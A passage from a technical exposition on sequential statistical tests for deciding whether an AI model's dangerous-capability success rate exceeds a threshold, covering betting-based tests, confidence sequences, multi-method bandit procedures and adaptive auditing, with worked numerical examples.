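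### The price of not knowing the gap

The best bet depends on the success rate, which the tester does not know. The table gives the approximate average number of trials needed to clear a model at a threshold of 20 percent with δ = 0.05, ignoring overshoot. Each single bet is the best one for a particular success rate.

| True success rate | Bet for 5 percent | Bet for 10 percent | Bet for 15 percent | A third of the money on each |
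|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 32 | 39 | 69 | at most 44 |
| 10 percent | 187 | 82 | 116 | at most 112 |
| 15 percent | no finite average | no finite average | 358 | at most 489 |

A poor choice of bet never raises the error rate, but it can make the test very long. For a model at 15 percent, the two larger bets lose money on average, and some tests that use only one of them never end. Splitting the dollar equally among the three bets avoids this. The combined money reaches 20 dollars by the time the best bet has multiplied its share by 60, which takes about 37 percent more trials than multiplying it by 20. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that the logarithm of the combined money is at most ln(1/w) lower than if the tester had put everything on the best bet, where w is the share the tester put on that bet.

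Three bets are still too few for a model at 19 percent, on which all of them lose money. To be sure of an answer for every model, the tester needs bets for ever smaller gaps. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and the tester prepares one bet for a gap of 1/2, another for 1/4, another for 1/8 and so on, and puts a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) on the bet for a gap of 1/2ᵏ. These shares add up to one dollar. For a model 1/64 (about 1.6 points) below the threshold, the right bet has a share of 1/42, so it must multiply its money by 840 instead of 20. That takes 2.2 times as many trials. For a gap of 1/1,024 the share is 1/110, and the factor rises only to 2.6. In general the test needs roughly

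[ln(1/δ) + 2 ln log₂(1/gap)] / d(p, γ)

trials on average, or up to about a third more if the gap falls between two of the prepared values. The second term in the brackets is the *log log* cost of not knowing the gap.

A better choice of bets can reduce the number of extra observations but not eliminate them. Roger Farrell proved this in 1964 for normally distributed results. If a test keeps its error limit for every nonzero gap, then for some gaps arbitrarily close to zero its expected number of observations is at least proportional to log log(1/gap)/gap², not just 1/gap². The bound cannot hold for every small gap, because a tester can favour a few particular gaps with large shares. In 2014 Jamieson, Malloy, Nowak and Bubeck extended the result to bandits, and their algorithm lil' UCB finds the best arm with a number of observations that matches the bound up to a constant factor.

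The minimum numbers of trials in the previous section omit the log log term because they come from comparing the true rate with one alternative rate at a time. The term hardly matters for a fixed gap and a very small δ, but at δ = 0.05 and a gap of 1/64, it contributes 3.7 in the bets above, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/δ). A tolerance band removes the term, since the tester no longer has to prepare for gaps below the minimum set by the band.

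### Intervals that stay valid

Betting can also produce an interval that the tester may read at any time. The tester starts with one dollar to bet against each possible value of the success rate, half on the true rate being higher and half on it being lower. When that dollar has grown to 1/δ dollars, the tester drops the value for good. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever dropping the true rate is at most δ. The values that remain after each trial form an interval, and the series of these intervals is called a *confidence sequence*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate.

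These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. The table applies the formula from Patra and Jha's simulation to a success rate near 50 percent, with the bets chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible at about 400 trials.

| Trials | Ordinary 95 percent interval, one look | 95 percent confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points | ±30.4 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±7.6 points |
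| 4,000 | ±1.5 points | ±2.6 points |
| 40,000 | ±0.5 points | ±0.9 points |

At its best, the confidence sequence is 55 percent wider than the ordinary interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many trials to reach the same width. The formula is valid for any scores between 0 and 1, but it gives needlessly wide intervals when the average score is near 0 or 1, because it assumes the scores vary as much as fair coin tosses.

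The e-process also detects real effects less often than a fixed test at the sample size the fixed test was planned for. When Patra and Jha gave the reading app a small effect, their e-process had detected it in 21 percent of trials by 200 pupils per group, while a fixed test planned for that size would detect it 52 percent of the time. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-process had detected it in 92 percent of trials. An analyst whose fixed test misses the effect at 200 cannot validly add more pupils. The e-process allows this, which is a large part of the benefit of its wider intervals.

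Testers who plan the number of looks at the data in advance can use a less strict cut-off than the confidence sequence above. Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's group-sequential test, a method from clinical trials that applies the same cut-off at every planned look. With ten looks, the cut-off is about 2.56 standard errors, compared with the usual 1.96 for a single look and at least 3.04 for the confidence sequence. Their framework starts with 600 examples and adds 100 at a time. They say that a user can stop for any reason and keep the guarantee, but they also assume that the number of looks is fixed in advance. The guarantee therefore holds if the user stops early, but not if the user takes more looks than planned.

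A case study on the Open VLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of vision-language models, includes a threshold decision. The procedure drops a model once its score is confidently below 60 points and stops testing the others once the score is known to within 2 points. It used 30 percent of the full benchmark's examples, compared with 50 percent without the 60-point rule, and dropped 86 of the 206 models early. The case study doesn't report how many of those 86 would have scored above 60 on the full benchmark, so it doesn't test the error rate.

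### Precise estimates and settled questions

One rule in that case study stops when it is clear whether the model is above or below the threshold, and the other stops when the estimate is precise. At a threshold of 20 percent, the best bet flags a model with a 50 percent success rate after about 14 trials on average. Estimating that rate to within 2.5 points takes more than 1,500 trials, even with an ordinary interval and a single look at the data. For a model with a 19 percent success rate, about 950 trials give the same precision, but the interval then runs from roughly 16.5 to 21.5 percent, which includes the threshold. A δ-correct test would need more than 8,000 trials on average to determine which side of the threshold that model is on.

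In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, an open-source tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents it as a response to the rising cost of evaluations, some of which now use hundreds of millions of tokens. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. After each batch of trials, optstop computes a *credible interval*, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, which contains the success rate with a stated probability given the data and a prior (a description of which rates were plausible beforehand). By default, it stops when the 97 percent interval is narrower than a width the user chooses, such as 5 points. It applies this rule both to repetitions of a single task and to a whole group of tasks. A second rule stops the test when more data no longer narrow the interval, even if it is still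 wide.

When a model almost never succeeds, the interval narrows quickly, and the test could end before a rare success appears. optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1 percent. Under a simple uniform prior, a run of only failures would meet a 5-point target after about 70 trials without this adjustment and about 350 with it (optstop's own model would give somewhat different numbers). Ruling out a success rate of 0.1 percent would take far more, 2,995 straight failures.

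Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and continuous) and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, each repeated 10 times, for roughly 2,000 trials. The tool ran all of them and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the trials, with an average of 81 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full-run score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5 percent, so the extra caution was never triggered, though Pilditch tested it separately.

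These results support using optstop for its stated purpose of estimating scores, but they do not make it a δ-correct threshold test. Its stopping rule does not use the threshold, so the final interval may include the threshold. The reported differences are between an early score and a later one that includes the same trials, and neither score is the true success rate. Pilditch also simulated data with known rates and found that nominal 94 percent intervals for pass-or-fail scores contained the true rate only about 80 percent of the time when tasks varied moderately in difficulty.

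Running a betting test on the trials that optstop selects doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model always fails 90 of 100 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 10, so its overall success rate is 5 percent. Once optstop retires the 90 predictable tasks, about half of the remaining trials succeed, and the betting test soon wrongly places the model above a 20 percent threshold. To prevent this, the tester would have to draw each trial's task at random from all 100. optstop avoids this error in its own estimates by modelling the tasks separately.

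### Whether stopping rules matter

Pilditch justifies the Bayesian approach with the *stopping rule principle*, the idea that the reason for stopping should not affect the conclusion. In the opening example, two successes in 20 attempts could come from a tester who planned 20 attempts, or from one who planned to stop at the second success, which came on attempt 20. The probability of the results is proportional to p²(1 − p)¹⁸ in both cases, so a Bayesian with a given prior reaches the same conclusion. An ordinary significance test gives different results for the two plans. If the true rate is 20 percent, the chance of a result at least this low is 21 percent under the first plan and 8 percent under the second. The principle is appealing because it seems odd that the same 20 attempts should mean different things depending on what the tester intended.

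Frequentists reply that the Bayesian guarantee holds only on average over the prior. Suppose a tester clears a model as soon as the probability that it is below the threshold reaches 95 percent. If the models' true success rates follow the tester's prior, at most 5 percent of the cleared models are above the threshold. But a model slightly above the threshold can have a nearly 100 percent chance of eventually being cleared if the tester continues long enough. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) make the same distinction in terms of betting in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, is a fair bet when averaged over the prior for the hypothesis under test, which is a weaker requirement than being fair at every success rate within that hypothesis. Patra and Jha note that stopping based on Bayes factors can fail to control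 false alarms under some widely used default priors.

The frequentist reply is stronger for a safety certificate because the developer and the public are unlikely to agree on a prior. Also, a developer who retrains a model until it barely passes produces models clustered near the threshold, where the average guarantee is least informative. The tester can still use a prior to decide how to divide the money among the bets. The test is short if the prior is accurate and longer if it is wrong, but the limit on false clearance holds either way.

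## Testing whether any of several success rates is above the threshold

The tests so far deal with a single success rate, but a safety team usually has several to consider. With five prompting methods and four sets of tools, for example, it can run a model in 20 ways, or arms, each with its own success rate. Misuse needs only one method that works, so a model often counts as above a danger threshold if any of these rates is above γ. The same reasoning applies if the arms are tasks instead of methods.

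The same kind of question arises in other fields. Kaufmann and colleagues mention testing whether every machine in a batch meets a guaranteed rate, and whether a pool of online workers includes one who is unacceptably careless. Their results are about the lowest rate, but swapping successes and failures turns them into results about the highest rate, which is the form this section uses.

### What each answer costs

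Let p₁ to p_K be the success rates of K methods, and p* the highest of them. Kaufmann and colleagues show that any δ-correct test needs on average at least

kl(δ, 1 − δ) / d(p*, γ) trials if p* is above γ,

kl(δ, 1 − δ) × [1/d(p₁, γ) + … + 1/d(p_K, γ)] trials if every rate is below γ.

To answer "above", the tester has to rule out the possibility that every rate is below γ. One method with a rate clearly above γ is enough for that, and the best method gives the most evidence per trial, so running only that method takes the fewest trials. To answer "below", the tester has to rule out, for each of the 20 methods, the possibility that its rate alone is above γ. The bound assumes that trials of one method carry no information about the others, so the tester has to gather enough evidence on each method separately.

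The table gives the minimums for 20 methods with a threshold of 20 percent and δ = 0.05.

| True success rates | Correct answer | Minimum expected trials |
|---|---|---|
| One at 40 percent, 19 at 10 percent | Above | 25 |
| All at 10 percent | Below | 1,445 |
| One at 15 percent, 19 at zero | Below | 542 |
| One at 19 percent, 19 at zero | Below | 8,599 |

Showing that a capability is present can take few trials, but showing that it is absent takes about 72 trials for every method with a 10 percent success rate. A single method just under the threshold can need more trials than all the others together. In the third row, the method at 15 percent needs 316 trials and the other 19 need about 12 each. A tester who runs all 20 methods equally often would have to run each one 316 times, for a total of about 6,300 trials, nearly 12 times the minimum.

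With a tolerance band from 18 to 22 percent, the tester only has to show that no method's success rate is above 22 percent, which lowers the minimum for 20 methods at 10 percent from 1,445 to about 1,060.

### The cost of the search

The figure of 25 trials applies only if the tester already knows which method to run. A real tester has to find that method and allow for the chance that a method below the threshold appears to be above it. If all 20 rates are just below γ and the tester allows each method a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64 percent. Dividing the error limit by 20 solves this, but it raises the evidence needed on any one method from 20:1 to 400:1.

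The answer "below" needs no such correction, so the tester can clear each of the 20 methods at the ordinary limit. "Below" is wrong only if some method is above γ. To give that answer, the tester would have to wrongly clear that method, which happens with probability at most 5 percent.

To reach 400 to 1, a method that succeeds 40 percent of the time needs about 57 trials, even with the best bet. A tester who rotates through all 20 methods would need about 1,145 trials in total. Adaptive sampling should need far fewer, but there is little theory on how many fewer. Kaufmann and colleagues derive a stronger lower bound that counts some of the trials spent searching, for tests that treat all methods alike at the start. Its extra term contains the factor 1 − 2δK³, which is −799 for 20 methods and δ = 0.05, so the term doesn't raise the bound here. Even with δ close to zero, it would add only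 about 0.03 of a trial in this example. They leave a better bound as an open problem.

### Choosing which method to try next

Under the simplest stopping rule, the tester maintains a confidence interval for each method that remains valid at every trial. The tester answers "above" when one method's interval lies entirely above γ, and "below" when every interval lies entirely below it. With the correction just described, this rule is δ-correct however the tester chooses the next method, and that choice affects only how long the test takes.

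One option is to run the method whose interval has the highest upper end, since that method is the main obstacle to answering "below". Kaufmann and colleagues prove that this confidence-bound rule is optimal for small δ when no method is above γ, but it wastes trials when a method is above γ. For example, suppose the results are normally distributed, one method is above γ, and 19 are equally far below it. By their formula, each of the 19 gets at least a ninth as many trials as the good method, so more than two-thirds of all trials go to methods that cannot settle the question.

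Thompson sampling has the opposite weakness. The tester starts with a prior for each method's success rate and updates it after each trial. To choose the next method, the tester draws a rate for each method from its current distribution and runs the method with the highest draw. As evidence accumulates, nearly all trials go to the method with the highest success rate. That is ideal for answering "above". But if every method is below γ, the tester keeps running the best one long after ruling it out, which delays ruling out the others.

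Suppose one method has succeeded in 30 of 300 trials, and another has failed in all 10 of its trials. With uniform priors, Thompson sampling picks the first method about 69 percent of the time, because that is the probability that its success rate is the higher of the two. But the first method's rate is almost certainly below 20 percent, while the second's still has a 9 percent chance of being above it.

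In *Murphy sampling*, which Kaufmann and colleagues named after Murphy's law, the tester draws a plausible rate for every method as before, but redraws the whole set until at least one rate is above γ. The tester then runs the method with the highest draw. In the example, more than 99.9 percent of the time this is the method with 10 failures.

The tester always acts as if some method were above the threshold, but the rule works well whichever answer is correct. If some method really is above γ, few sets of draws are discarded after a while, and Murphy sampling becomes ordinary Thompson sampling. If no method is above γ, draws above γ occur only by chance, mostly for the method with the weakest evidence against it. Running that method strengthens the evidence, so the next draw above γ is more likely to come from another method. Over time, each method's share of the trials approaches the share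 that minimizes the number of trials needed to answer "below". That share is proportional to 1/d(p, γ). The tester only has to choose the prior, though drawing takes longer as draws above γ become rarer.

Jourdan and Réda (2023) point out in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* that the optimality proof covers the length of almost every individual run as δ shrinks, but gives no upper bound on the expected number of trials.

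### Pooling methods that look strong

When several methods are above the threshold, computing a separate interval for each one wastes evidence. Suppose the threshold is 20 percent and all 20 methods have a success rate of 30 percent. If the tester has tried each method 11 times, no single method has enough trials to show that its rate is above the threshold. But the combined success rate over all 220 trials is probably close to 30 percent. If the average rate is above 20 percent, at least one method's rate must be too, because an average can't be higher than the highest rate in it.

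Kaufmann and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule that can pool the results of any group of methods. The tester divides the error limit equally among the group sizes, then equally among the groups of each size. Ignoring some slowly growing terms, pooling all 20 methods requires evidence of 400 to 1, the same as the separate rule requires for one method. At a success rate of 30 percent, both rules need about 213 trials to reach that level, but pooling lets the tester spread them over all 20 methods. A method judged alone needs stronger evidence under the pooling rule, 8,000 to 1 instead of 400 to 1, so pooling can slow the test when only one method works.

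Two simulated experiments tested these rules on normally distributed data with standard deviation 1. In the first, ten arms had means evenly spaced on both sides of the threshold. Murphy sampling finished sooner on average than the confidence-bound rule under every stopping rule tested, and pooling finished no later than separate intervals. In the second, five arms all had means between 0.5 and 1 on the safe side of the threshold. Murphy sampling and the confidence-bound rule performed about equally well, and Thompson sampling took far longer.

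A larger simulation with 100 arms and δ = 0.1 varied how many arms were past the threshold, with the rest exactly on it. Pooling did better than separate intervals in every case. It also did better than a rule that adds up the evidence from each arm, except when about 70 or more arms were equally far past the threshold. In the first two experiments, none of the procedures ever gave a wrong answer, which means the tests required more evidence than was necessary to stay within their error limit. Even at the smallest δ in the first experiment, Murphy sampling had not yet concentrated on the best arm as fully as it should in theory, so the asymptotic results are a rough guide to tests of ordinary size.

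Jourdan and Réda study a closely related task, in which the tester must also name one arm above the threshold if there is one. Their rule, APGAI, is greedier. If any observed average is above the threshold, the tester runs the arm with the strongest evidence of being above. Otherwise, the tester runs the arm with the weakest evidence of being below. They compared APGAI with Murphy sampling and other rules in simulations with 100 arms and δ = 0.01, varying the number of arms above the threshold from 5 to 95. Murphy sampling took longer to stop when more arms were above the threshold, because it kept exploring among them, while APGAI's stopping time hardly changed.

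That comparison used separate intervals for every rule, so Murphy sampling did not benefit from pooling, which helps most when many arms are good. Some APGAI runs also become very long when the good arms differ a lot, which matters for capability tests. This happens because a greedy tester can settle on a method barely above the threshold and never return to a much stronger one. Adding some forced exploration fixed this in the paper's simulations.

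### One pot of money for every method

Betting can also avoid the correction for the number of methods. If all 20 methods are at or below γ, the tester has no profitable bet, whichever method comes next. Starting with a single dollar and carrying the balance from method to method therefore gives a valid test of whether any method is above γ. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves this in general form. The tester can answer "above" on reaching 20 dollars, however many methods there are. For a method with a 40 percent success rate, avoiding the correction cuts the trials needed on that method from about 57 to about 29.

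The drawback is that losses on weak methods shrink the shared pot. With the best bet for a 40 percent success rate, the average loss from one trial of a 10 percent method takes nearly two trials of the 40 percent method to recover. Because each bet may depend on all earlier results, a tester can reduce these losses by betting little or nothing on a method until it looks promising. Sandoval and colleagues' rule, SPRUCE, chooses the next method to try using an optimistic estimate of how fast money would grow by betting on it. They prove that, as δ shrinks, its expected number of trials matches that of a tester who knew the best method from the start.

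The tester can use the shared dollar only to answer "above". To answer "below", the tester still needs a separate bet against each method, but can run those bets on the same trials. As with a single rate, the full error limit applies to each answer.

### Methods that nobody listed in advance

Testers often invent their next attempt after seeing how the last one went, so they have no fixed list of 20 methods. The shared bet still works, because it only has to be fair when the tester places it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use the same idea for audits where a person or program searches for an AI system's weak spots. They note that practitioners often do this with only 10 to 50 hand-picked cases, and ask what such a sample can establish.

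They study reliability, so a high score is good. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all use (5 percent in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a target q. For a dangerous capability, the subgroup becomes a method, and "average score below q" becomes "success rate above γ".

The audit tests two hypotheses at once. The *model's null hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists. To test this, the auditor bets that answers will be wrong in whichever subgroup looks weakest, and reports a failure once it has 20 dollars. The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy finds failing subgroups within m cases and selects only failing subgroups from then on. If the data reject this hypothesis, the model passes. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the audit needs no correction for testing both.

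A pass takes longer than a failure because, before case m, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can have seen exactly the same results as one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can pass a sound system before case m more often than its error limit allows, so the betting for a pass starts only then. With a target of 85 percent, each correct answer can multiply the money by at most 1.18, so the auditor needs at least 19 correct answers to reach 20 dollars. With m = 40, the value in their main experiments, the earliest possible pass comes at about the 58th case, so an audit of 50 cases could end in a failure but not a pass. A failure can come after only three wrong answers in a row if the auditor bets on an accuracy of 50 percent.

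The main simulation used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers instead of a real model's. The simulated system was weak in chemistry, and each audit ran 100 times with at most 250 cases per run. An adaptive auditor retrained a small group of neural networks after every case to predict where the system would fail. It detected the weakness more often than auditors with a plan fixed in advance. The most successful version also estimated the failure rate and split its bets across different starting times, because finding the weakness might take a while. An auditor told the weak subgroup in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases. But chemistry makes up 42 percent of the questions, so the weakness was much easier to find than one rare prompt that unlocks a dangerous skill.

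The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' housing, safety and drug use from clinical notes. Overall, the system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time, above the target of 83 percent, but 11 of its 28 categories fell below the target, the worst at 58 percent. Over 40 repeated audits of at most 400 cases each, the adaptive auditor shifted its sampling toward the weak categories. It needed more cases than an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

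In the GPQA simulation, the auditors with fixed plans often passed the flawed systems. Zhou and colleagues call this mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those particular audits, but warn that readers may take it as evidence of general robustness. Formally, a pass shows only that at some point from case m onwards the auditor was testing a subgroup on which the system met its target. A poor auditor can therefore pass a flawed system by testing subgroups on which it does well.

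### What "below" covers

Zhou and colleagues prove that if an auditor's strategy always ends up on failing subgroups when there are any, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget m grows, so a pass in the limit would mean that no failure mode exists. Sampling at random while fitting an accurate enough model of the scores would meet this condition in the long run. But no finite audit reaches that limit, and nobody can tell from its results whether the strategy would have found a failing subgroup eventually. The theorem also ignores subgroups smaller than the minimum share. A prompt that only a determined attacker would write may make up almost none of ordinary use, so it could work every time without counting as a failure mode.

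Zhou and colleagues advise auditors who write their own test cases to describe the result in terms of how they generated the cases, because their idea of typical use may differ from actual use. Any failure they find is real, though it may affect fewer users than they think. If they find none, that result applies only to the kinds of case they thought to write.

The lower bound leads to the same conclusion for capability tests. The tester needs about 72 trials to rule out each method with a 10 percent success rate, and so can't rule out a method that nobody has tried. A result of "below" for 20 methods therefore applies only to those methods as the team ran them, and weak elicitation can make even their success rates too low.

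A tester can learn something about untried methods by drawing methods at random from a larger, well-defined collection. Suppose more than 5 percent of the methods in the collection are above γ. Then a tester who draws 62 of them and tests each at δ = 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of clearing them all. If the rates are around 10 percent, this takes at least 4,500 trials. Even if all 62 are cleared, up to 5 percent of the collection could still be above γ, and an attacker would look for exactly those methods. Jourdan and Réda name the case of infinitely many arms as a subject for future work.

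A developer who pays for testing has a reason to keep the list of methods short. Five methods at 10 percent need at least 361 trials, compared with 1,445 for 20, and a short list is also less likely to include a method that works. Someone with no stake in the outcome should therefore draw up the list, and the certificate should include it. The tester can add methods during the test without weakening the guarantee, as long as each new one must also be cleared before the answer is "below". Dropping an uncleared method should count as changing the question.

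## Sorting every success rate, and finding the highest one

Once a team knows that some prompting method works, it usually wants to know which ones do. A developer has to find all the working methods to block them, and an evaluator may have to report which of 50 tasks a model can do reliably. Bandit theorists call this the *thresholding bandit* problem, in which the goal is to decide whether each arm's success rate is above or below γ. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares it to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass, whereas finding the highest success rate is more like a contest.

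### Sorting with a fixed error limit

A δ-correct procedure must now place every arm on the correct side of γ, with at most a probability δ of making any mistake. Its minimum cost is the same sum over arms as for the answer "below" in the previous section, but the sum now applies even if some arms are above γ, since one strong arm no longer settles the question:

E[N] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) × [1/d(p₁, γ) + … + 1/d(p_K, γ)].

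In the earlier example, three prompting methods had success rates of 5, 26 and 28 percent, and the threshold was 20 percent. With δ = 0.05, sorting the methods above or below the threshold takes at least 28, 252 and 144 trials respectively, or 424 in total. Showing only that some method is above the threshold takes at least 144 trials.

The sum understates the number of trials needed because all the answers must be right at once. The simplest valid procedure tests each arm separately with an error limit of δ/K, which raises the minimum for the three methods from 424 to about 631 trials. This correction matters less as δ shrinks.

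Each arm needs its own evidence, so separate tests use the same total number of trials whether the tester finishes one before starting the next or alternates between them. The tester saves trials only by stopping each test as soon as its result is clear. The order of the trials still matters if the budget may run out before every test is finished, or if someone can use the early results.

### Sorting on a fixed budget

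Locatelli and colleagues designed a rule for the case where the budget may run out. They call it APT, for "Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding". Let h be half the width of the tolerance band, so that h = 0.02 for a band from 18 to 22 percent. APT has four steps:

1. Run every arm once.
2. For each arm, compute √n × (|p̂ − γ| + h), where n is its number of trials so far and p̂ its observed success rate.
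3. Run the arm with the smallest value, then return to step 2.
4. When the budget runs out, report every arm with p̂ at or above γ as "above" and the rest as "below".

Suppose that after 140 trials the three methods stand as follows:

| Successes / trials | Observed rate | Value in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 40 | 5 percent | 1.08 |
| 10 / 40 | 25 percent | 0.44 |
| 18 / 60 | 30 percent | 0.93 |

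APT runs the second method next. If that method's observed rate stays near 25 percent, APT keeps running it until the method has had about 177 trials, when its value reaches the third method's.

The value in step 2 roughly measures how clearly an arm lies on one side of the threshold, and APT always tries the least clear arm next. In the long run, each arm's share of the trials is proportional to 1/(gap + h)². Arms with true rates of 5, 26 and 28 percent get about 12, 54 and 34 percent of the trials.

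The sum of these inverse squares,

H = 1/(|p₁ − γ| + h)² + … + 1/(|p_K − γ| + h)²,

measures how hard the whole problem is. Here it is about 291, and without a tolerance, halving every gap would multiply it by four. For success-or-failure data and a budget of T trials, Locatelli and colleagues prove that APT makes a mistake with probability at most

exp(−T/(16H) + 2 ln(K(ln T + 1))).

In the example, this bound falls to 5 percent only after about 47,000 trials. By a normal approximation, with the trials split in the long-run proportions, the actual error is about 2 percent after 500 trials. The theorem gives the form of the error's decline as the budget grows, but its bound is far too loose for choosing a budget.

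The lower bound has the same form. It applies even to a tester who knows how far each arm is from the threshold and that at most one arm is below it, and who only has to find out which arm that is, if any. For normally distributed results with variance 1, every strategy has an error probability of at least exp(−3T/H − 4 ln(12K(ln T + 1))) in at least one of the possible cases. The upper bound on APT's error probability for the same kind of data has T/(64H) in place of 3T/H, so APT is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. That factor could be as large as 192.

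APT doesn't require the budget or the variance in advance, and the tester can stop it at any time. But it doesn't provide a certificate, because its error bound depends on H, which the tester doesn't know. It is safer to use APT only to choose the next arm, and to run a betting test with error limit δ/K on each arm. If the budget runs out, the tester can then list the unsettled arms as undecided.

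Finding the best arm on a fixed budget is harder in one respect than sorting arms by a threshold. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) shows that a tester who doesn't know how hard the problem is may need more trials by a factor of order log K. This disproved a common belief based on fixed-confidence results, where the tester doesn't need this extra factor for small δ. One explanation is that a tester can estimate an arm's distance from a known threshold γ using that arm's results alone, while finding the best arm depends on distances from the highest rate, which is also unknown. Locatelli and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a tester who knows the highest rate can use it as the threshold and avoid the extra factor.

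### Reporting arms as they are found

Suppose three of 20 methods succeed 40 percent of the time and the other 17 succeed 10 percent of the time. Sorting them all takes at least 1,300 trials at δ = 0.05, but the three working methods account for only 76 of those. If the tester finds those three methods early, engineers can start on the safeguards while the test continues.

*Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) studies procedures that report each arm as soon as there is enough evidence that it is above the threshold, and stop after ruling out the rest. One of its motivating examples is the search for effective drug doses, where patients are few and doctors can use any dose that works well enough.

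Their algorithm, HDoC, runs the arm with the highest value of

p̂ + √(ln t / 2n),

where t is the total number of trials so far. This favours arms that look strong, with a bonus for those that have had few trials. HDoC reports an arm when p̂ − √(ln(4Kn²/δ) / 2n) reaches γ, and drops an arm when p̂ plus the same margin falls below γ. For small δ, the number of trials it needs to report the first few good arms depends mainly on those arms. The others add a much smaller term, of order log log(1/δ) each instead of log(1/δ). APT would be a poor choice here because it concentrates on the arms closest to the threshold, which take longest to settle.

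The error limit holds for any order of trials, so a tester can combine HDoC's order with a more efficient reporting rule. With 20 arms and δ = 0.05, HDoC's own rule reports an arm with an observed rate of 40 percent after about 228 trials. The best bet from the previous section needs about 57. HDoC's near-optimality is also a result about very small δ. Kano and colleagues' lower bound for the first report is

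[ln(1/(2δ)) − m] / d(p₁, γ),

where m is the number of arms above the threshold. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.3, so with three good arms the bound is negative and says nothing.

### Finding the highest success rate

The contest is called *best-arm identification*. Its minimum cost depends on how the tester divides the trials among the arms. Let w_a be the share of trials that go to arm a. The tester has to rule out every set of rates λ under which a different arm would be best, and an average trial supplies evidence of Σ w_a d(p_a, λ_a) against such a set. The hardest set to rule out is the one for which this sum is smallest. Garivier and Kaufmann choose the shares that make this smallest value as large as possible:

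1/T* = max over w of [ min over λ of Σ w_a d(p_a, λ_a) ].

They call T* the *characteristic time* and prove that every δ-correct procedure needs at least T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ) trials on average.

With two arms, the hardest set of rates to rule out is the one in which both arms have the same rate, somewhere between their true rates. For arms at 40 and 38 percent, that shared rate is about 39 percent. An average trial then supplies evidence of only 0.00021, so finding the better arm takes at least 12,600 trials. Sorting both arms against a 20 percent threshold takes at least 56 trials, because the tester only has to rule out rates 18 or 20 points away. The table gives the minimums for a few other pairs, again with γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

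| True success rates | Sort both | Find the higher |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 38 percent | 56 | 12,600 |
| 10 and 8 percent | 120 | 4,300 |
| 40 and 10 percent | 98 | 42 |
| 60 and 21 percent | 8,590 | 33 |

In the last row, finding the best arm is easy and sorting the arms is hard. The number of trials needed for sorting depends on the arms' distances from γ, while the number needed to find the best arm depends on the distances between the arms. If two arms both succeed exactly 40 percent of the time, a tester can still sort them in a minimum of about 50 trials, but neither is better. Garivier and Kaufmann exclude ties by assuming that one arm is strictly best.

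With more than two arms, no simple formula gives the best share of trials for each arm. For success rates of 50, 10 and 2 percent, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate that the arms should get about 39, 42 and 19 percent of the trials, so the second-best arm gets the most.

The tester can't compute these shares in advance because they depend on the true rates. After each trial, Garivier and Kaufmann's *Track-and-Stop* algorithm recomputes them as though the observed rates were correct, then runs the arm that is furthest behind its share. But if any arm has had fewer than √t − K/2 trials, where t is the total number of trials so far and K is the number of arms, the algorithm runs the least-tried arm instead. With four arms and 400 trials so far, each arm would need at least 18. Without this rule, a few unlucky failures at the start could make the algorithm stop running the best arm permanently.

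To decide when to stop, Track-and-Stop uses a rule named after Herman Chernoff. It compares the leading arm with each rival through a likelihood ratio. The top of the ratio is the highest probability that any rates can give the results if the leader is at least as good as the rival, and the bottom is the highest probability if the rival is at least as good. For a leader a and a rival b, the logarithm of the ratio is

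Z = n_a d(p̂_a, p̂_ab) + n_b d(p̂_b, p̂_ab),

where p̂_ab is the success rate of the two arms combined. The test stops when Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) for every rival.

For example, suppose two methods have 80 and 60 successes in 200 trials each. The combined rate is 35 percent and Z is about 2.2, or odds of 9 to 1. The stopping level is then 9.7. If the observed rates stayed the same, the test would stop after about 2,050 trials, more than four times the minimum of 480. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the stopping rule keeps the error within δ, whatever order the trials come in. They also prove that the expected number of trials approaches the minimum as δ goes to zero, but at δ = 0.05 it can still be far above the minimum. Their simulations suggest that a lower stopping level, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), would also keep the error within δ, but they had no proof of this. That level would end the test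 in this example after about 920 trials.

### Choosing a method before a fresh threshold test

Ranking elicitation methods is useful to a threshold test if the team can afford to run the full test with only one of them. For example, the full test may consist of long agent tasks that cost hundreds of dollars each, while a set of short tasks is enough to separate strong prompting methods from weak ones. The team doesn't need to prove which method is best. A method that succeeds 38 percent of the time will do almost as well as one that succeeds 40 percent of the time, so it isn't worth running 12,600 trials to tell them apart.

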